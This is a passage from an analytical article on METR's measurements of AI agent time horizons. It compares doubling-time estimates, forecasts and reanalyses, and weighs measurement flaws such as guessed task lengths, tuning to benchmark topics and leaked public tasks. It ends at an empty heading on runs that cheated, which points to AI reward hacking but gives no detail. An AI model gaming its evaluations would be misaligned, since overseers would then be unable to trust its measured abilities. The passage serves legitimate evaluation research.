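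METR's original chart had task length doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal, in their reports on the update, both give the original figure as about four months, which could easily confuse readers. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost unchanged from four months but implies nearly twice the speed of progress when compared with seven, and neither comparison uses the same task suite and period for both figures.

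### Would a seven-month trend have predicted these results?

Another way to test the seven-month figure is to project it forward from March 2025 and compare the result with later models. This avoids fitting a new trend line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little over 11 months later. The horizon should then have been

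60 minutes · 2^(11.4/7) ≈ 185 minutes

or about three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and even the lower bound is 5.3 hours.

Shorter doubling times fit the Opus 4.6 result better. Doubling every 4.3 months, the TH1.1 rate from 2023, predicts 6.3 hours, and doubling every 2.9 months, the TH1.1 rate from 2024, predicts about 15 hours. The result counts against doubling every seven months, but it doesn't help to choose between the shorter times because both predictions are inside its interval.

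An error in either horizon could still explain why the forecast missed. The upper end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval is 106 minutes, and doubling every seven months from there gives 5.5 hours, which just reaches the interval for Opus 4.6. For the forecast to hold, METR must have underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and overestimated Opus 4.6's, both by nearly as much as the intervals allow. The two models attempted largely the same tasks, so the errors are more likely to be in the same direction.

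One reason to expect an error of this kind, though, is that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans tends to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models, as METR noted in March 2026. One rough method suggested that a correction would lower them by about 30%, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 8.4, and a 60% cut would lower it to 4.8, both still well above three hours.

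The starting model makes more difference. Here is the same seven-month forecast for the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, starting from five different models:

| Starting model | Released | Horizon on TH1.1 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.3 hours |
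| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.8 hours |

The seven-month rate fails clearly from the first two models, is right at the lower bound from o3, and passes from the last two. (These starting horizons predate the March correction, which could lower the last two forecasts by up to a fifth, to about the lower bound.)

Later starting points give weaker tests, however. A forecast that begins with Claude Opus 4.5 covers only two and a half months. In that time the horizon should grow by just over a quarter at the seven-month rate and by about half at a four-month rate, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to distinguish the two. A late start also can't detect earlier acceleration, because Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon already includes the fast growth between February and November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasonable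 starting point because it had the longest horizon when METR published the seven-month figure, so anyone using that figure to forecast in March 2025 would have started there.

By November 2026, the gap was larger. Twenty-one months is three doublings at the seven-month rate, so the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to eight. If the reported working week for GPT-6 Astra refers to its 50% horizon, the actual figure was about 40 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months would predict 57 hours, and one of 4.3 months about 30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was measured on TH1.1 and GPT-6 Astra on TH2, so a difference between the suites could account for some of the gap. To explain all of it, TH2 would have to produce horizons five times as long as TH1.1 does.

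In April 2026, Lee similarly projected that models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028 if task length continued to double every six or seven months. If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is correct, a model could already complete 40-hour tasks before the end of 2026.

### Cotra's forecast and revision

The calculations above were made after the results were known, when it is easy to choose a test that fits them. Cotra published her forecast in advance, on 14 January 2026. Her median for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, so she saw roughly a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than 40 hours.

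Counted from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, each of her figures implies a doubling time over the following 13 months:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| January, median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| March, revised guess | Over 100 hours | Under 3.0 months |

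The 80th percentile matches the 4.3-month doubling time that METR published two weeks later as its main estimate for models since 2023. So in January, a well-informed forecaster who already allowed for some acceleration put the chance of faster growth than that at only about 20%.

When Cotra revised her forecast on 5 March, she relied more on the long tasks Opus 4.6 had completed, and on examples from outside METR's suite, than on the model's estimated 12-hour horizon. She thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the less precisely specified kind of software task in METR's suite. She also warned that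 METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure a horizon that long.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of 40 hours is well above her January median, about level with her 80th percentile, and less than half of her revised guess of 100 hours. To reach 100 hours by the end of December, the best horizon would have to double 1.3 times in the roughly six weeks after METR's update, unless a model that METR has not yet measured is already far ahead. Her January forecast was probably too low and her revised one too high, though she made both before the task suite used for this measurement existed.

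## Did progress speed up, or was seven months wrong from the start?

A doubling time of seven months was about right for the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, and people still disagree about what kind of change that was.

METR's points allow three descriptions. With a steady exponential, the doubling time never changes, so the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. With a break, the line has one slope until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. With superexponential growth, the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. In a simple version, the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the one before, so the number of months that n doublings take is

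D · (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

This total never exceeds D/r, however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. Neither a steady exponential nor one with a break ever becomes infinite, so the three curves can nearly match over the past and still give very different forecasts.

### How the start date changes the answer

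METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time ranged from 196 days for models since 2019 to 89 days for models since 2024. Splitting the record at two of OpenAI's models helps explain the difference. This table uses TH1 horizons, which go back to GPT-2.

| Stretch | Horizon | Months | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 49 | 7.3 | 6.7 months |
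| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 14 | 0.8 | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 9.2 to 289 minutes | 18 | 5.0 | 3.7 months |
| Whole period | 2 seconds to 289 minutes | 81 | 13.1 | 6.2 months |

Each row depends on only two models, so the doubling times are rough. But the first row is hard to reconcile with the idea that seven months was wrong from the start. If the horizon had doubled every four months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it would have doubled 12 times instead of seven. That would require a horizon of less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2, or nearly three hours for GPT-4. If anything, the newer suite makes the early years look slower, because it cut GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes, which would mean one doubling every 7.3 months.

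The trend since 2024 looks especially fast because it leaves out most of the pause after GPT-4. Measuring from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which includes both the pause and the recovery, gives a doubling time of 5.6 months on TH1 and 5.0 months on TH1.1. Some of the fast growth since 2024 therefore made up for the pause, but not all of it, because Opus 4.5 was well above the extrapolated pre-2023 trend.

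An average over many years also responds slowly to a recent change. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for five years and then every 3.5 months for one year. That makes 12 doublings in 72 months, an average of one every six months. This average is correct for the whole period, but it is only one month shorter than before, even though the current rate has doubled. Over the following year, the horizon would grow fourfold at the average rate but almost elevenfold at the current rate.

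METR's rebuild didn't change the doubling time since 2019, but the points then fitted a straight line slightly less well. A change in the rate late in the period would worsen the fit, but so could ordinary noise.

Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so growth in that period probably looks faster than it was. This can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7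 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to Claude Opus 4.5's five hours. The horizon still doubled every 3.7 months over that range, where difficulty does rise roughly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

The record up to 2025 does little to separate the three descriptions. We can make each of them pass through GPT-2's two seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, and then compare their forecasts for a year later:

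| Description | Doubling time in late 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 6.2 months | 18 hours |
| Break at GPT-4o | 3.7 months | 46 hours |
| Superexponential, each doubling 5% shorter than the last | 4.3 months | 38 hours |

The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is more than twice the steady forecast and falls between the other two forecasts. A steady exponential looks wrong, but the estimate is too uncertain for a gap of a few hours to favor either a break in the trend or superexponential growth. Those two forecasts differ a great deal later on, and in this example the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon around the end of 2032.

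### Moss's reanalysis and Kwa's reply

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis by Moss from early 2026, makes the same point with the full set of task results. Moss replaced METR's two steps with one, using a method from educational testing that assigns each student an ability and each exam question a difficulty. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

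Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A linear trend means a constant doubling time, a quadratic trend means superexponential growth, a power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. On the TH1.1 data, all four predicted success rates with nearly identical accuracy. The linear trend gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), very close to METR's own figure.

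But the projected dates for the 50% horizon to reach a given length were far apart. Moss connects the longer threshold below with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its forecasts of fully automated coding.

| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
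| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. With the S-curve, the horizon almost never reaches either length. The intervals in the table only cover uncertainty within each shape, so anyone who quotes the interval from a single row will be far too confident. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

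Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied that Moss had left out useful data. METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa thought some of the four shapes would fit those early models badly. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be a linear trend and a power law only slightly faster than exponential. If so, strongly superexponential curves would lose much of their support.

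Moss added the older models and fitted the four curves again. They still fit about equally well, and their scores were even closer than before, so the early data narrowed the choice less than Kwa had expected. However, adding the older models also produced a visible kink in the record, just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thought a broken line looked better than a straight one but didn't fit one, because the computation took too long. The reanalysis therefore shows that METR's data can't distinguish among the four smooth curves, but it didn't test whether a broken line would fit better than all of them.

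*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) goes further than Moss and favors an S-curve in which growth begins to slow in June 2025. Later models instead showed faster growth. The longest horizon METR had measured by that June was o3's two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours eight months later. On its results page, METR gives a general reason to distrust S-curves fitted this early. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

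### Epoch AI's test

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so a close fit is weak evidence. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, judged curves by how well they predicted later data from earlier data. It included the broken line that Moss had skipped.

The test used four measures of ability. One was METR's time horizon on TH1.1, on a logarithmic scale. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The researchers built a mathematics index from several sets of problems, including school competition questions and the very hard FrontierMath. They built a similar index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. To each measure they fitted eight curves:

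| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A new rate, and possibly a jump, when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A new rate from whatever date fits best, if any |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
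| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at time t0 |

Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

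For the time horizon, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. They then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the data. This is close to what a forecaster would have faced at each date. The researchers measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

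Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, the paper repeats the analysis on four versions of the data: one with only record-setting models, one with only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and two that give every day equal weight. It also drops single observations, or blocks of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would rank first. The main conclusions hold in all four versions of the data.

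Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the time horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all models predicted best.

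This is the strongest evidence for a break, because the steady trend did worse at predicting, which is what people most want it for. The size of the speed-up is less certain. Epoch AI compared the curves on data that mostly start in 2023, so the slow period includes the pause after GPT-4. In the table of stretches above, growth after GPT-4o was almost five times as fast as between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but only 1.8 times as fast as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. "Two to three times faster" is relative to the slow period just before the speed-up, so applying it to the seven-month average would probably overstate the change.

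The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. The researchers chose their eight curves in 2026, when it was already well known that reasoning models mattered. Predicting later data protects against fitting noise, but a forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to put a break there. Within the same few months, developers were also using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning in training, so the test is much better evidence of when the change happened than of what caused it.

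The result also did not rule out superexponential growth. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 is an exception, though not a strong one. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress. It also gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

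Moss used the models from 2019 onwards but didn't fit a broken line, and Epoch AI's broken lines covered almost no models from before 2023. Fitting a broken line to the whole record would be a fairer test of whether the rate changed from its old average or only recovered from a slow year.

### How the forecasts turned out

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt thought progress had most likely sped up modestly. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, about 50% faster than usual. But he noted that the data could also fit a one-time jump with o3 in April, followed by growth closer to the old average. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years or so, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

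This was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, a doubling every 170 days gives about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours if we start from its longer horizon on TH1.1. A jump at o3 followed by a doubling every seven months gives only about 13 hours. All three are well below a working week. A doubling time of 170 days is also 5.6 months, which is above the interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months that Kinniment and colleagues gave in November.

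The tenfold-a-year argument, made on LessWrong soon after METR's January rebuild, was that growth sped up in 2024. The evidence was a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone. The ECI had also started to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This reading has held up better, since METR's November figure implies the same yearly growth. The argument came with a forecast that growth would return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet, although a slowdown in the last few months would barely affect it.

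Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up more than ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months, and that ratio would persist if growth then returned to the seven-month rate.

The main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI agent that can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes could keep going on a task of almost any length. Similarly, a person who can manage a project of several months can usually manage one of several years, because the skills are mostly the same. Such an agent's horizon would have no limit, which a constant doubling time can never produce. Anyone who expects AI to match people on tasks of every length should therefore expect the doubling time to shrink at some point.

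In 2025, Greenblatt expected superexponential growth to make little difference until models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. After many doublings, the data still fitted a plain exponential well. He also thought that people need the full range of skills only once tasks take a few months, and that AI models would reach that point later than people do. He put the chance that superexponential growth would halve his 170-day doubling time before models could do those month-long tasks at 10% or 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it at about 35%.

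The time horizon has grown from GPT-5's level to the working week reported in November 2026, doubling about every 114 days if we start from GPT-5's TH1 figure, or every 135 days if we start from its TH1.1 figure. So far, that is faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the 85-day doubling that would have settled the matter in Kokotajlo's favour, and models have not yet reached month-long tasks at an 80% success rate.

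By spring 2026 Greenblatt had changed his mind about part of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months and wrote that several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He now thought growth was already superexponential on software engineering tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and inexpensive to check. An agent can write its own tests for these tasks and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. He estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, when he had expected it to be about four times as long.

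This is good evidence that horizons on such tasks had become very long, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. The four was a prediction, not an earlier measurement, so the difference between four and 20 doesn't show how fast the gap grew. To call the growth superexponential, we would need to measure a series of models on the same easily checked tasks and find that their horizons doubled in less and less time.

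The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts included a superexponential curve for the time horizon. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, another LessWrong user pointed out that this curve reached four hours by the end of 2025 and called the result strong evidence against the curve. The curve did turn out to be too steep. Kwa puts METR's 80% horizon for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, two and a half doublings short of four hours.

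The project's own checks, which cover many predictions besides the time horizon, also found slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at roughly 65% of the pace they had forecast, and later at about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%. The measurements count more against this particular forecast than against the general argument for superexponential growth, because growth could be superexponential but speed up later than the scenario assumed.

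The group's estimates of the current rate did better. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Their reasons included the faster trend on TH1.1 and new models that continued the fast growth since 2024. Both revised figures are inside METR's November interval, but the earlier estimate of 5.5 months is not.

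Agreement on the current rate did not settle how much the trend would accelerate. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people still strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can change forecasts vastly. They measure the trend against effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the horizon's growth could speed up even if those inputs grew steadily. They also doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough for an AI company to prefer AI to its human programmers. They therefore added two other ways to forecast automated coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

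A second speed-up may have begun since then. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a sign that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and moved their forecasts earlier. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

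METR's November time horizons don't show that the rate of progress doubled. TH1 gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for models since 2024. If the horizon had kept pace with the abilities in the assessment of work inside Anthropic, that time would have fallen to about 1.8 months, just below the bottom of METR's interval. An acceleration of 1.3 times would shorten it to only 2.8 months, well inside the interval. Kinniment and colleagues also tested only public models, and a faster rate would appear first in work inside Anthropic.

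## Could the faster rate come from the way it is measured?

Measurement could explain some of the faster rate, but no known error is large enough to make a true doubling time of seven months look like 3.6 months. Critics have found many faults in METR's method, but most of these affect the length of the horizons without affecting how fast they grow.

Suppose every measured horizon is too long by the same factor c. Then

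log2(c · h0 · 2^(t/D)) = log2(c · h0) + t/D

The slope is still 1/D, because c only moves the whole line up.

A measurement error changes the measured doubling time only if it is proportionally larger or smaller for newer models than for older ones. Suppose the measured task length is c times the true length. If the true length doubles every D months and c doubles every B months, the measured length doubles 1/D + 1/B times per month. For a true doubling time of seven months to look like the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported, B would have to be about 7.4, and the exaggeration would grow more than ninefold in two years. If the fast rate is an artefact, either one error must keep growing like this or several smaller ones must add up to the same effect.

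### New tasks and new software

The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 increased the measured growth rate since 2023 because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. METR considers such a shift a natural result of adding tasks without a strict rule for choosing them.

Most of the effect comes from the GPT-4 models at the start of the period. Within 2025, the new suite raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by only 7% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the doubling time between those two hardly changed. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the new suite lengthened the measured doubling time from 3.4 months to 6.2. The change of suite can therefore explain part of the faster rate since 2023, but not the fast growth during 2025.

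METR also changed the software in which it runs the agents. It replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A scaffold that suits newer models better than older ones would exaggerate growth, so METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
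| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months in Vivaria and every 3.4 months in Inspect, so the software alone might make growth look about a tenth faster. Even that may overstate the effect, because when METR compared three of the models on the new tasks, the horizons differed by at most one minute for GPT-4o and three minutes for o3.

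METR has run models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found no significant difference from its own, plainer scaffold. People who use coding agents every day often complain that the plainer scaffold might hold back the newest models and make growth look too slow, because developers now build their models to work in their own products.

Token budgets, which cap how much text an agent can process in one run, could make progress look slower or faster than it is. A fixed cap would cut off long tasks more often than short ones, and so understate what the newest models can do. If METR raised the cap for newer models, that would favour them. But a larger budget may make little difference, since agents that worked for longer in the *AgentTime* experiments got the same score on nearly two thirds of the tasks.

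### Long tasks that nobody timed

The human times for most long tasks are estimates. In TH1, METR timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. TH1.1 has timings for only five of 31 such tasks, and TH2 also relies mostly on estimates.

Errors in estimating the length of long tasks could distort the rate, because only the newest models can do those tasks. If researchers overestimate the length, only the newest models' horizons come out too long. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that such an error could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025, an objection Thomas Kwa reports in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method. Kwa thinks that even an error tied to task length would not affect the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

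Kwa is right about the long-run trend, but he doesn't answer Cunningham's objection. Suppose bad guesses made Opus 4.5's estimated horizon twice its true length, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was correct. Correcting the error would remove one doubling. There were 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, so the average doubling time would rise from 6.2 months to 6.7. There were only 2.4 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so the doubling time over that period would rise from 3.7 months to 6.4. A twofold error in the longest horizons would therefore remove most of the 2025 speed-up.

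In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry compared researchers' guesses of how long tasks would take with the times people later took to complete them. He calculated that 80% of guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. A single guess can therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but a model's horizon would double only if many guesses were off in the same direction.

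Barry also capped task lengths at eight hours, since he was fairly confident that several of the longer tasks take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%. If we take the full 15% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time rises from 3.7 months to 4.1. Barry notes that the cap would miss some errors, such as a two-hour task that someone estimated at six hours.

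TH2 is more open to this kind of error. Errors in guessing task length would explain the whole gap between GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon and the seven-month forecast only if the guesses were, on average, five times too high for week-long tasks and about right for hour-long ones. An average error that large would be extreme, since Barry's factor of four describes individual guesses. But his figure comes from tasks short enough for people to have finished them, and guesses about a month of work may well be worse.

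### Errors in the times people took

The measured times are also uncertain, because a different person might have taken half or twice as long. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if METR's times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other. Every horizon moved by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.5's horizon of a little over five hours could be anywhere from about two hours to 12. But doubling times moved by less than 10%, which would keep a figure of 3.6 months between about 3.2 and 4.0.

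Several other measurement choices also mainly raise or lower the estimated task lengths rather than change how fast they grow. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make task times about 25% longer. Timing engineers from AI companies would make them shorter. There is no obvious reason for either choice to affect 2023 models differently from 2026 ones.

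Failed human attempts could matter more, since people fail long tasks more often. Someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them more than five hours, but METR leaves that attempt out. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest model and the largest to the newest, growth would be faster by only a fifth of a doubling over the whole record.

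ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data. METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, which would make the newest models' horizons too short as well. The true rate would then be even faster than METR's, so this bias could not make a seven-month doubling time look shorter. The opposite bias could, if the people who attempt the very longest tasks are slower than those who did the short ones. That may happen if, as Lee suspects, good programmers won't leave their jobs for several weeks.

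Random errors in the human times matter too, even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include many people who got lucky. To estimate the effect, Barry added increasing amounts of noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to any model before Opus 4.5, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

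Barry warns against relying on that number. When he added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. But the direction of the correction is probably right, and it makes the estimated growth slower because it lowers only the newest models' horizons.

Correcting the horizons of one or two new models doesn't shift a fitted trend very far. Suppose 11 models are spread evenly over 33 months and the fitted doubling time is 4.3 months. If the newest model's horizon is twice what it should be, correcting it raises the doubling time to 4.6 months. Correcting the same error in the newest three models raises it to 5.0 months.

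### Training on similar tasks

If developers train more heavily each year on tasks like METR's, models could improve faster at those tasks than at software work in general, which would raise the measured growth rate.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, explains how training on similar tasks could lengthen a model's measured horizon. During 2025 the best models' horizons went from about one hour to four, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. The paper that introduced HCAST lists the topic of each HCAST task, and most of those between an hour and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A developer could write or buy practice tasks on these topics, and solving just one or two more of the 14 would significantly lengthen a model's horizon.

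shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's chart. Companies have commercial reasons to train on these skills, and OpenAI has been open about doing so for its Codex models. But the effect on the chart would be the same.

The small number of tasks may also have made the starting point too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the model's failure on all of them lowered the estimate. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because the skill is dangerous. If so, 59 minutes understates the model's general ability, and growth since then looks faster than it was.

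TH1.1 makes the small sample somewhat less of a concern, since its larger suite hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon or the growth in horizon from that model to Opus 4.5. But the new tasks also came from HCAST, so training on HCAST's topics would have given a developer an advantage on them too.

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a model might have seen them in training. To test whether this affected the results, Barry recalculated the horizons with only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

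Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, an agent tries to get the best score it can, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at that kind of problem. Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

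So leaked tasks don't explain the trend. But this is little evidence against shash42's main argument, because practice on similar tasks would help a model with private tasks as much as with public ones. Kwa partly agrees. He says developers can train on anything that a program can score, so METR could avoid overestimating real-world performance only by building more realistic tasks than the developers do, which is hard. He also says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but it may still pick the kinds of work that are about to become easy for AI.

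A common reply is that other benchmarks show similar growth. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR Graph*, rejects this reply in a response to readers at the newsletter Transformer. He argues that those benchmarks share METR's errors, because the leading companies tune their models aggressively for all of them and many also rely on guessed human times.

If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, Opus 4.5's would have been about 2.4 hours. METR measured 5.3 hours. To explain the difference, training on similar tasks would have to have more than doubled the horizon in nine months, on top of any general improvement. That is conceivable, and nothing in METR's own data rules it out. But some of what a model learns from practising security contests and machine learning must be real skill in those fields, so it would be wrong to subtract the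 whole effect of training.

shash42 also argues that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. This part of the critique is weak. It's true that one can roughly reproduce the trend from each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks it passed. But as a commenter on the post replied, whether a model falls on the line also depends on when it comes out. If the next model to solve an extra task had taken three years to arrive, its point would be far below the line. A METR employee swapped in a deliberately crude curve, and the horizons still grew exponentially.

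### Runs that cheated

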